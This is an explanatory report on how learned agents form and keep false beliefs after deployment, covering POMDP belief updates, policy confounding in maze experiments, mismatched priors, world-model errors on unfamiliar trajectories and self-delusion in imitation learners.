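# False beliefs in learned agents after deployment: how they arise, why some persist, and how they are detected and corrected

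## What a false belief is in a learned agent

A learned agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Examples include game-playing programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate a computer. Training gives the agent assumptions about its environment, and the people who deploy it often add more in their instructions. Once the agent is in use, some of these assumptions turn out to be false, as happens with any learner. But an agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, so a false assumption can keep it from making the observations that would have corrected the assumption.

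In this report, a belief is anything an agent treats as true of its environment, with some degree of confidence, in its behaviour, internal state or statements. This definition does not assume that neural networks have opinions in the human sense. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has an exact version of the idea.

### Acting on what one cannot see

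A delivery robot carries parcels between two offices. The short route goes through a courtyard with a gate, and the long route goes around the block. The gate is either locked or open, and the robot cannot see which from the loading bay. A lamp at the corner of the courtyard shows green more often when the gate is open, but it is unreliable, and the robot can see it only from the short route. Whether the gate is locked or open is the *hidden state* of the environment. The colour of the lamp, when the robot sees it, is an *observation*. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose a route, given everything it has observed and done so far.

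Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the rewards, how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and two sets of probabilities. P(s' | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s' when the agent takes action a. P(o | s', a) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a leads to state s'.

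In principle the best choice depends on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out the standard way to compress it. The probabilities of the possible states given that history, which they call the belief, contain everything in the history that matters for acting well. And the agent can keep the belief current one step at a time. If b(s) is the probability it gave to state s before acting, then after action a and observation o the new probability of s' is

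b'(s') ∝ P(o | s', a) Σ_s P(s' | s, a) b(s)

The rightmost term, b(s), is the old belief, which serves as the prior for this step. The sum applies the environment's dynamics to it by weighting the probability of moving from each possible earlier state to s' by the probability that the world was in that earlier state. P(o | s', a) is the likelihood, the probability of what the agent observed if s' is the true state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent computes the right-hand side for every state and divides by the total to make the probabilities sum to one.

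Suppose that on Monday the robot gives probability 0.7 to "locked" and 0.3 to "open". Overnight, a locked gate stays locked with probability 0.9, and an open gate becomes locked with probability 0.2. The probability of locked on Tuesday is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for open. The robot sets out on the short way and sees a green lamp. Green has probability 0.1 when the gate is locked and 0.8 when it is open, which gives 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069 for locked and 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.248 for open. Dividing each by their total, 0.317, gives probabilities of 0.22 for locked and 0.78 for open. Nearly all of the change since Monday comes from the likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of open, since the overnight update lowered the probability of locked by only 0.01.

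If the robot had taken the long way, it would have seen no lamp whether the gate was locked or open. The likelihood ratio would have been 1, and the belief would have stayed at 0.69. The likelihood term includes the action a because an agent's actions determine how much it can find out.

False beliefs can enter this calculation in two places. First, the belief b can be wrong on a particular day through bad luck. The lamp shows green one time in ten in front of a locked gate, so a robot that updates on it can reason correctly and still be mistaken. Second, the two sets of probabilities can be wrong. They are also beliefs, about how gates and lamps behave in general, and errors in them are harder to correct because the formula takes them as fixed. When such an assumption fitted the agent's training data or instructions but is false in deployment, it is a *spurious belief*. An agent can revise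 it only by treating it as another unknown in the hidden state.

### Why one may speak of beliefs in a trained network

Developers rarely write this formula into a modern agent. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why something like it still appears in networks with memory that are trained on many related tasks.

A network can be trained to predict tosses of coins with different biases. At the start of each training episode, the trainer resets the network's memory and picks a coin at random, without giving the network its bias. The network receives the tosses one by one, and before each toss it outputs a probability of heads. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up. Over many episodes, the sequences follow a mixture of the coins' distributions, weighted by how often the trainer picks each coin.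 The expected penalty is smallest when the network's predictions match those of the mixture. By the rules of probability, the mixture's prediction for the next toss is the average of the coins' predictions, weighted by each coin's posterior probability given the tosses so far. Training that lowers the penalty therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian updating. If all biases are equally common, the best forecast after t tosses with h heads is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so the memory only needs to hold two counts. This updating happens in the network's memory while its weights, the trained parameters, stay fixed.

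A similar argument applies to agents that act for reward. Their ideal is a Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the highest expected reward when the prior matches the mix of training tasks. This policy explores (acts to gain information) exactly as much as is needed to maximize expected reward.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on fourteen tasks with computable Bayes-optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item of a random sequence. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used task parameters newly drawn from a known distribution. For each task, they trained ten LSTMs, recurrent networks that pass a memory state from each step to the next. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably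 from the optimal agents, and runs that started from different random weights converged on the same solution.

Two agents can behave alike but compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained network and the optimal agent. They trained a small translator network to map one agent's states onto the other's, then checked whether the translated states matched and whether they produced the same outputs. The optimal agent could stand in for the trained network almost perfectly. The reverse worked less well, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, the optimal agent ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may end up in different states. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks matched the optimal agent's states well, apparently because a large random network responds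 differently to every history, and a strong enough translator can recover almost anything from those differences. This is a reason to be wary of any claim to have located a belief inside a network.

These results hold for the distribution of tasks on which the networks trained. The optimal agent in the comparison used that distribution as its prior, and the test episodes were drawn from it. A network that has learned to be a good Bayesian in training still uses the training frequencies as its prior in deployment. If the frequencies in deployment are different, the network can form false beliefs even when training went well.

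The match is also weaker on harder problems. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid little, but the size of its payout revealed which arm paid 5. Agents trained on reward alone learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use what it revealed. Agents that also trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards learned the optimal policy, and their internal states were closer to the Bayesian ones.

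The evidence on whether language models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule is mixed. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) tested transformers, the architecture behind language models, and found that the gap between their predictions and the Bayesian ones nearly vanished after three or four examples. But these transformers were trained on purpose-built mixtures of regression problems. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting Bayesian structure in the software that controls language-model agents, cites critiques that pretrained language models may depart from Bayes' rule when treated as full belief-updating agents. For language models it is therefore safer to use "belief" in the wide sense, meaning what the system treats as true in its behaviour and statements, and to leave open how well it updates.

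### Where a belief sits and how long it lasts

The delivery robot's assumptions about gates in general are in its network's *weights*. They last until somebody retrains the network, and every copy of the robot shares them.

The agent keeps what it has learned about this gate today in the network's memory state, which the literature confusingly also calls a hidden state. A language model keeps such information in its *context*, the text it can read when it produces its next output, including the record of the task so far. These beliefs last for an episode or a conversation. In the training scheme of Ortega and colleagues, the trainer resets the memory at the start of every episode, which erases whatever the agent had worked out in the previous one.

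Finally, some agents write notes and read them in later tasks. A line such as "courtyard gate locked, use long way" lasts until someone deletes or overwrites it, even if the model that wrote it has been replaced.

The memory state holds b, but the weights determine how the network revises b after each observation, and training determines which beliefs the memory state holds at all. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on mazes and hill walks and measured how much information their memory states carried about the exact belief. In one maze, where the agent sees a sign at the start and must remember it down a corridor of length 50, this information rose to about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. When they added variables irrelevant to reward, the memory states' information about those variables declined over training.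 An agent may therefore have almost no belief about something that did not matter in training, even if it matters in deployment.

### Four kinds of deployment shift

A deployment shift is any difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it encounters in use. It helps to identify which part of the agent's calculation the shift makes wrong.

*Observations* can change while the world behind them stays the same. If someone fits a new lamp, green may no longer mean what it did, and the agent's learned P(o | s', a) is then wrong. Kuo and colleagues produced a mild case with the Tiger task, a standard test in which opening the door to a treasure gives a reward of 10, opening the door to a tiger gives −100, and listening first gives −1. They trained agents on a version in which the tiger moves about and listening gives the right answer 70% of the time, then tested them at 80%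 without further training. Agents trained on reward alone could not take full advantage of the more accurate evidence and averaged −25.56, while those also trained on prediction averaged −15.94, near the optimum.

The environment's *dynamics* can change, which makes the agent's P(s' | s, a) wrong. If the building's owner permanently removes the lock, a robot that still expects open gates to lock themselves one night in five will find its belief drifting back towards "locked" whenever it goes without fresh evidence.

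*How often each task occurs* can also change, which makes the prior wrong even though every task is familiar. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to predict the moves of simple random agents. Some networks saw only populations whose members each nearly always repeated a single move, while others saw more erratic populations. Each network came to approximate Bayes-optimal inference for its own population. It predicted new agents from that population better than new agents from another, because its inference was still sound but its prior no longer fitted.

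The last kind of shift is in the *agent's own trajectories*. The gate, lamp and task mix stay the same, but the agent encounters sequences of events that its behaviour in training never produced, because someone moved it, its policy changed, or the task runs longer. Ortega and colleagues point out that how a network handles combinations of input and memory state that never occurred in training depends entirely on how well it generalises. In the experiments of Lambrechts and colleagues, memory states carried less information about the correct belief as the experimenters mixed in more random actions, though the loss was moderate. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks trained on 20 steps still did well at 30. The damage can be worse where training involved policy confounding, a correlation between observations and rewards that exists only because the agent follows a particular policy.

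### Error and persistence

An agent can form a false belief and soon correct it. Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a subgoal before collecting its favourite object. In one case out of ten, stepping on the subgoal made the other objects swap places at once. The agents saw only a window of five squares by five. When a swap happened inside the window, an agent became much less likely to head back to where the favourite object had been. When it happened outside, the agent set off for the old location. An extra output, which was trained to report object locations from the same memory state but had no influence on the agent's actions, also still gave the old location. This was a false belief in the full sense, but it was short-lived. The agents corrected course as they moved on, because swaps had been part of their training and they had learned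 how to respond to them.

The case would have been less clear from the movements alone, because an agent that heads for an empty square may have a false belief about the square or the wrong goal.

A false belief that does not go away this way persists for one of three reasons. The first is that *the evidence never arrives*. Suppose the courtyard lock is gone, but the robot still uses the old overnight probabilities. Nothing it observes on the long way is evidence about the gate, so its belief settles at the long-run value those probabilities imply, a two-in-three chance that the gate is locked. If a wasted trip to the gate takes long enough, a robot that tries only to minimize today's delivery time will take the long way indefinitely, and every trip will go as expected.

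The agent may also *receive the evidence but misread it*. If the new lamp shows green for "locked", every look at a locked gate moves the robot's belief by a factor of eight in the wrong direction, so looking more often makes the error worse. An extreme version can occur even without a faulty lamp. Because the update multiplies probabilities, a possibility that the agent gives probability zero, and that its dynamics never lead into, stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

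In the remaining case, *the agent does not keep the correction*. The robot tries the gate on Tuesday, finds it open, and uses the courtyard all day. Overnight its memory resets. On Wednesday it starts again from its weights, or from an old note that nobody changed, and takes the long way.

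## How training produces beliefs that fail in deployment

An agent can do well throughout training and still form beliefs that fail in deployment. Its own habits may have narrowed its experience so much that it mistook a coincidence for a rule. Its prior may fit the training tasks so closely that the agent is slow to accept anything else. Or it may plan with a learned model of its environment that is accurate only in the places it usually visits.

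### Policy confounding

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The direct corridor to the coffee machine is shorter than the way through the printer room, so in training the robot enters the printer room only when someone has asked for copies. It learns that being in the printer room means somebody wants copies, which is true only because of the routes it chooses. When something later blocks the corridor, the robot sets out for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy, although the office and the orders otherwise work as they always did.

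In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together. Policy confounding gets its name because the common cause is the agent's policy.

The main demonstration is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the left end and must then walk right to the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start. It therefore seems to need to remember the signal until it reaches a goal, and it can do so because its network receives a stack of past observations.

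Early in training the agent wanders, so its location carries little information about the signal. Once it finds the shortest paths, it takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, starting with its first move. The paths do not overlap, so from the second step onward the agent's location reveals the signal. The agent can then ignore the signal itself without losing any reward.

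For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that saw green now stands where it has previously stood only after seeing purple. If it chooses its goal by location rather than by the color it saw, it walks to the purple goal and gets −1 instead of +1. Every cell and route involved was also available in the original maze.

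The agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's latest experience. Their return, averaged over ten runs, rose at first on both the normal and the icy maze. Once the agents settled on their preferred paths, their return fell on the icy maze but stayed high on the normal one.

Suau and colleagues also tested whether the agents had stopped using the signal. At each cell, they gave the policy network the same stack of observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, switching the colour made a large difference in the top right cell, close to the goals. By 30,000 steps the difference had shrunk, and by 100,000 it was gone. Meanwhile, the effect of switching grew at the starting cell. So the agent had learned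 to use the signal near the goals, then unlearned this with further training.

### Markov and π-Markov representations

To say precisely what went wrong, we need the idea of a state representation. In the maze, the full state s is everything the agent has observed and done so far: locations, actions and the signal. A representation Φ(s) keeps some of these variables and drops the rest.

The representation is *Markov* if an agent that sees only Φ(s) can predict the reward and the next represented state as well as one that sees all of s. This means that for every state s and action a, R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a), and the probability of each next represented state is the same given Φ(s) and a as it is given s and a. The smallest Markov representation of the T-Maze contains the initial signal and the current location.

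The representation is *π-Markov* if the same equations hold for the states that a policy π visits and the actions π takes there, even if they fail elsewhere. Under the optimal policy, location alone is π-Markov from the second step on. A policy that never moves needs no variables, because it gets the same reward at every step.

Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one and sometimes needs fewer. Whenever it gets by with a proper subset of them, the policy has confounded it. They define confounding with the do-operator from causal inference, which stands for setting a variable by outside intervention. An agent that follows its usual policy and arrives at the green goal always receives +1. If somebody places it at the green goal regardless of how the episode began, it receives +1 or −1, depending on the signal:

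R^π(L = green goal) = +1, but R^π(do(L = green goal)) = ±1

A representation is confounded if, for some state, the two sides differ in the reward or in what happens next. The ice is such an intervention because it sets the agent's location regardless of the signal.

Confounding can also lead an agent to rely on irrelevant variables. If an agent always starts in the same place and takes the same route, the number of steps elapsed predicts where it is, and it may learn to choose its actions by that number. Suau and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which game-playing agents relied on background clouds or the game timer.

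A neural network can form these habits because it shares its parameters across states, so practice on one path can change its behaviour in others. An agent with a separate table entry for every state would not form them. When thousands of nearly identical episodes fill the network's training data, it can ignore a variable that mattered earlier without penalty. The risk is therefore greatest late in training, when the agent appears to be fully trained.

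### Attempts to prevent it

Two other mazes test the same idea. In Key2Door, the agent must pick up a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the end, but it can't see whether it has the key. In training it always has the key by the time it nears the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key, and wrongly infers from its location that it has it. In Diversion, the agent sees both its row and its column, but its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. This shows that policy confounding does not depend on hidden information or memory.

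PPO failed in the changed version of all three mazes. DQN (deep Q-network) performed optimally in both versions long after its policy had settled. DQN trains on samples from a replay buffer, which stores experience from many earlier policies. Mixing this experience breaks up the correlations that any one policy creates.

That protection depends on the buffer's size. DQN kept its performance on the icy maze with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but its performance declined with a buffer of 10,000. The buffer discards its oldest contents first, so a small one soon holds only the latest, very similar trajectories. Keeping 10% random actions throughout training, instead of phasing them out, restored DQN's performance with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones had a similar effect.

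Random actions also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door. Figures in a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why. Even an agent that moves left or right at random has the key in 83.2% of its visits to the spot next to the door, because it starts close to the key. If 20% of its actions are random and the rest are the best available, it takes the better of the two actions 90% of the time and has the key in 99.9% of those visits. It therefore almost never reaches the door without the key, which is the case that would break the habit. More random actions would produce that case more often, but too many change which policy is best, and random actions can be dangerous in a physical system.

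The follow-up paper's main subject is a quantity inside the learning algorithm. Methods such as PPO raise or lower the probability of each action they sample according to a score. One possible score is the Q-value, Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Another is the *advantage*, which subtracts the average value V of the situation as the agent represents it. Researchers normally use the advantage because it makes learning less noisy. Suau shows that it also acts against policy confounding. For any representation Φ,

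A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is the share of this state-action pair among all the pairs that the agent represents in the same way, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs in that group. A pair's advantage shrinks as the pair occurs more often. The table gives values from Key2Door for an agent that represents only its location and moves right, towards the door, from the last cell.

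| Probability of taking the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values are 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. An agent trained on them strengthens "move right" by the full amount after each success and changes nothing after a failure, which scores 0. An agent trained on the advantage soon changes almost nothing after a routine success, but it changes a lot after a rare failure. In all three mazes, agents trained on the advantage did well in both the original and the changed versions, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the changed ones.

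The earlier PPO agents already used advantages and still failed. Suau suspects the cause is a step in most PPO implementations that normalises the advantages in each batch before the update, which undoes the scaling. The agents coped with the changed Key2Door only when he switched this step off. Larger batches, another way to get rare cases into each update, helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

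It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reweighting itself. The T-Maze has several equally short routes to each goal. Agents trained on the advantage kept using a mixture of them, while those trained on Q-values settled on one route for each signal. This wider experience alone might explain part of the difference. Reweighting also needs at least a few examples to reweight, and a policy that never reaches the door without a key provides none. Suau draws no conclusion about environments more complex than these mazes.

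### Evidence from larger environments

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested agents that control simulated walking bodies. They trained ten agents for each combination of four algorithms and four bodies, 160 in all. They then had one agent control a body for a while before another took over mid-movement. The handover points came from the first agent's best runs, so a competent controller could have continued from them.

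On the two-legged Humanoid, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of cases when they continued from their own states, and in 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in random seed. For soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38%. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture, and it often fell while trying to get from another agent's posture to its own. On the four-legged Ant, which is much harder to tip over, PPO agents failed in only 3% to 4% of takeovers. When Lan and colleagues restarted some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in its training, SAC's failure rate fell by more than two-thirds in most settings.

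Suau and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of policy confounding. That is plausible, since an agent that always holds the same posture can tie its actions to that posture. But an agent may also fall because it never learned to balance from an unfamiliar position, with no misleading correlation involved. A high failure rate is consistent with both explanations. In the T-Maze, the colour-switching test distinguished between them.

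Spurious correlations can also come from the environment itself. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity, which the car does not observe, causes the pattern. The car may learn to link darkness with light traffic and then drive badly on the night of a big public event. More exploration would not have helped, because traffic is light at night whatever route the car takes. They instead train the agent for the worst case over a range of possible behaviours of the hidden cause. This method outperformed the others they tried on eight driving and manipulation tasks.

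Exploration is a more natural remedy when the agent could have reached the unfamiliar situation from its usual starting points, as in the icy T-Maze. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, under restrictive conditions, that more varied exploration and replay improve performance on such reachable tasks. Its experiments also found a benefit on similar but unreachable tasks. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) suggests that this second benefit arises because training on more states works like adding varied examples to a dataset, and encourages the network to represent its inputs in a way that carries over to unreachable tasks.

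### A prior fitted to the training tasks

A belief can also fail when the agent's behaviour had no part in producing it. Suppose that the coin-predicting network from the previous section trains on coins whose probability of heads follows a Beta(20, 20) distribution, which becomes its prior. This distribution has its centre at 0.5, and about 95% of the coins have a probability of heads between 0.35 and 0.65. The best estimate after n flips with h heads is

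(20 + h) / (40 + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as 40 earlier flips, half of them heads. In deployment the agent meets a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. On average it sees 0.9n heads in n flips, so its expected estimate is (20 + 0.9n)/(40 + n). This is 0.58 after 10 flips, 0.70 after 40, and 0.80 only after 120. With the uniform prior of the earlier example, the expected estimate is (1 + 0.9n)/(2 + n), which reaches 0.80 after 6 flips.

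To move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 on a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, an agent needs three new flips for each flip its prior is worth and for each flip it has already seen. If the trainer never changed a coin during an episode, the agent has no reason to expect a change. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, 500 of them heads, its prior and experience together are worth 1,040 flips. If somebody then swaps in the 0.9 coin, the agent needs 3,120 more flips to reach 0.8.

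The belief moves slowly towards the truth. The agent only watches, and the flips arrive whatever it predicts. In the original example, the gap between its expected estimate and the true bias of 0.9 is 16/(40 + n) after n flips, which shrinks towards zero. This is possible because the Beta(20, 20) prior gives some probability to biases near 0.9.

But the formula describes an ideal Bayesian agent. Under Beta(20, 20), a coin with a bias of 0.9 or more turns up about once in ten billion draws, so the network's training has in practice never included one. How the network generalises determines whether its estimate keeps rising after a hundred flips that are nearly all heads.

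*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) studied how networks behave outside their training range. The networks, which included recurrent networks and transformers, predicted sequences of coin flips in which the coin changed at unannounced points. The study compared them with exact Bayesian algorithms, one of which assumes that a sequence has a 50% chance of a change at its midpoint, that each half then has a 50% chance of a change at its own midpoint, and so on. It measured each predictor's regret, the extra prediction error compared with a predictor that always knows the current coin's bias.

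When the test sequences followed the training pattern, the best networks of nearly every design came close to the exact algorithm. They adapted quickly after each change because they had learned from the training data how often and where to expect one. Genewein and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences whose segments had random lengths. Networks trained on the midpoint pattern did slightly better on these than the exact algorithm for that pattern. But among the better networks, those that had fitted the pattern more closely seemed less robust to the shift, because they had learned a more specific assumption about when coins change, which was wrong for the new sequences.

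Networks trained on sequences of 256 flips also got worse relative to the exact algorithm as the test sequences grew to 4,096 flips, though they remained reasonably good. Networks trained on 32 flips did worse on both shorter and longer sequences than networks trained on those lengths. Part of this loss comes from the prior, because the likely change points under the midpoint rule move when the length changes. These results are for streams of zeros and ones, where the exact answer can be computed. For richer data it usually cannot, so it is harder to tell how much of an error comes from the prior and how much from poor generalisation.

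### World models that hold only on familiar trajectories

Some agents learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state and reward for each action, and use it to plan or to practise on imagined experience. Developers train the model to make small errors on average over experience collected by an existing policy, so errors in states that policy rarely visits barely affect the average. The *out-of-trajectory problem* arises when a new policy, developed inside the model, differs so much from the old one that it relies on the model's predictions about those states.

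*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an example with four regions. The agent starts in region 1. If it keeps taking action a₁, it eventually reaches region 2, where action a₃ leads to region 4, and every step in region 4 gives a reward of 1. Action a₂ in region 1 leads to region 3, where every action has a negative reward. The policy that collects the data takes a₂ with a tiny probability, so region 3 is almost absent from the training data, and the model predicts a reward of 20 for some of it.

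Such an error barely shows in training. If the true reward is −1 and one recorded step in 10,000 comes from the affected part of the region, the error of 21 adds only 0.0021 to the average reward error. But a planner chooses the policy with the highest predicted return, and because 20 per step is more than 1, that policy is to take a₂ every time. In the real environment, this policy sends the agent straight into region 3 and does worse than the one it was meant to improve on.

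This kind of planning tends to lead an agent to regions where its model is too optimistic. If the model had instead predicted −20 for region 3, the agent would have avoided the region, and the error would have had no visible consequence. An optimistic error leads the agent to experience that could correct it, provided that the model is still being trained.

Delgrange and colleagues describe a related failure, the *confounding policy update*, in which the agent's representation merges two states that need different actions. From the start, the agent reaches state s₂ with probability 1 − ε and state s₃ with the small probability ε. Its current policy nearly always takes a₁, which is worth about the same in both states, so the agent loses nothing by merging them. As in the T-Maze, this policy makes a necessary distinction look unnecessary. Through occasional exploration, the agent then learns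 that a₂ gives a reward of 2 in s₂. It has hardly ever tried a₂ in s₃, where the reward is −2/ε. If ε is 0.1, always taking a₂ yields 2 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, an average of −0.2. An agent that cannot tell the two states apart therefore does worse by switching to a₂, even though a₂ is the right action in s₂.

This happened in a toy maze to an agent trained with PPO. It learned to represent the two critical cells as one, always took the safe action, and got a return of about 4.8. An agent trained with DeepSPI, the algorithm that Delgrange and colleagues propose, represented the cells separately, chose the right action in each, and got a return of about 8.

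Their remedy is to limit how far each new policy can move from the one that collected the data. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must stay close to 1. If this ratio stays below 1/γ, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future reward at each step, they can bound the difference between the return the model predicts and the return the agent gets. The bound depends on the model's errors on the old policy's data, which the developer can measure. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the ratio must stay below about 1.01. If the old policy took an action once in 1,000 steps, a single update could raise that only to about 1.01 times in 1,000.

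That is very restrictive, and DeepSPI does not enforce it strictly. It uses a PPO-style penalty that removes the incentive for larger changes, and it includes the model's errors in the score that the penalty limits. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI performed better overall than PPO alone or PPO combined with a standard form of model learning. It also predicted what would happen next more accurately. A simple variant, which trained its policy only on imagined experience, did learn in several games, but its median score was below the baselines.

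Staying close to the old policy keeps the agent from acting all at once on its prediction of a reward of 20 in region 3, but does not correct that prediction. If each small step brings fresh data from the region, the model can improve before the agent depends on it. However, the limit on policy updates does not protect the agent if something in deployment pushes it directly into region 3.

MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, also seems to benefit from limiting what its model predicts. The model predicts only rewards, values and likely actions, not what the program will observe, and MuZero uses it to search through possible futures before each move. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero agents trained on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, comparing the rewards that the model predicted for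 sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The further a policy was from the one that had collected the training data, the less accurately the model predicted its value. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate unfamiliar policies, which limited how much planning could improve on what the agent already did.

But the search favours actions to which MuZero's policy network already assigns high probability, and the model is most accurate on these actions. He et al. found that this bias reduces the damage from the model's errors. The bias also makes MuZero's results in familiar play a poor guide to how well its model would predict the consequences of moves it seldom makes.

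## When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

An agent that learned by imitation can also acquire a false belief by acting. Developers record an expert at work, train a network to predict what comes next in the recordings, and then have the network do whatever it predicts the expert would do. The expert often knew something that the recordings leave out, so the network learns to treat the expert's actions as evidence of what the expert knew. When the network later produces the actions itself, they are no longer evidence of that, but the network still treats them as if they were. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

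### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The network trains on recordings that contain only the expert's choice and what was in the chosen box.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. Before the expert moves, the network gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

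P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2, respectively. These probabilities are correct for the expert.

When the network itself plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Its record then looks exactly as it did when the expert opened box 1, so it forms the same belief, with certainty, that the prize is in box 1. The same would happen with box 2, so the network is always certain that the box it picked holds the prize, and it is wrong half the time, when the box holds a frog.

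A random pick says nothing about where the prize is, so the probability should have stayed where it was:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

### Conditioning and intervening

As in the definition of policy confounding, the do-operator marks a value that somebody set rather than observed. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler, whose running time depends on the season. If the farmer notices that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes, she learns something about the time of year, but not if she turned it on for ten minutes herself. The pavement gets equally slippery either way. Setting a variable therefore still tells you about its effects, but not about its causes. Updating on an observed value is called *conditioning*, and updating on a value one has set is called *intervening*.

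For an agent that takes action a and then observes o, the two updates are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true. An agent can learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it chose the action. Reinforcement learning normally treats actions as values the agent sets rather than as data, so the delivery robot's belief formula omits this factor.

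Leaving the factor out is correct only if the prize was in place before the choice. If a host waited for the agent to pick a box and then put the prize in it, picking box 1 would make θ equal to 1. The recordings would look the same in both cases, so the agent needs to learn the causal order from another source.

It also matters that the agent still has all the information it based its choice on. If it had read a clue, opened box 1, and then forgotten the clue, its choice would be reasonable evidence of what the clue said.

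### Repeated rounds

In the original game, the agent looks into the box, which reveals the error immediately. If the expert is perfect, the formula then no longer works, because a frog has probability zero under both hypotheses. The false belief can last longer if the feedback is noisy and the expert sometimes errs.

In an invented example, the boxes keep their contents for many rounds. After each choice, the agent gets a "right" or "wrong" signal that is accurate 70% of the time. The expert in the recordings chose the right box 90% of the time. The prize is in box 1, but the agent believes it is in box 2 and keeps choosing box 2.

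The belief is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of box 2's probability to box 1's, because the pieces of evidence then add up. The expert is nine times as likely to choose box 2 when the prize is there as when it is not, so each choice of box 2 adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds. A "wrong" signal subtracts ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and a "right" signal adds the same amount. Since 70% of the signals are "wrong", the feedback subtracts an average of 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85 ≈ 0.34 per round, and the log-odds of the false belief still rise by about 1.86 per round on average.

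Starting from even odds, the agent would still believe after ten "wrong" signals in a row that the prize is in box 2, at more than 700,000 to 1. An agent that did not treat its own choices as evidence would conclude from the same signals that the prize is in box 1, at nearly 4,800 to 1.

Feedback that is 95% reliable removes about 2.65 per round, more than the 2.20 that the agent's choice adds, so the false belief shrinks. The break-even reliability is about 93%, or 90% if the agent also imitates the expert's mistakes by picking the other box one time in ten. In that version, a firmly held false belief shrinks on average only if the feedback is more reliable than the expert.

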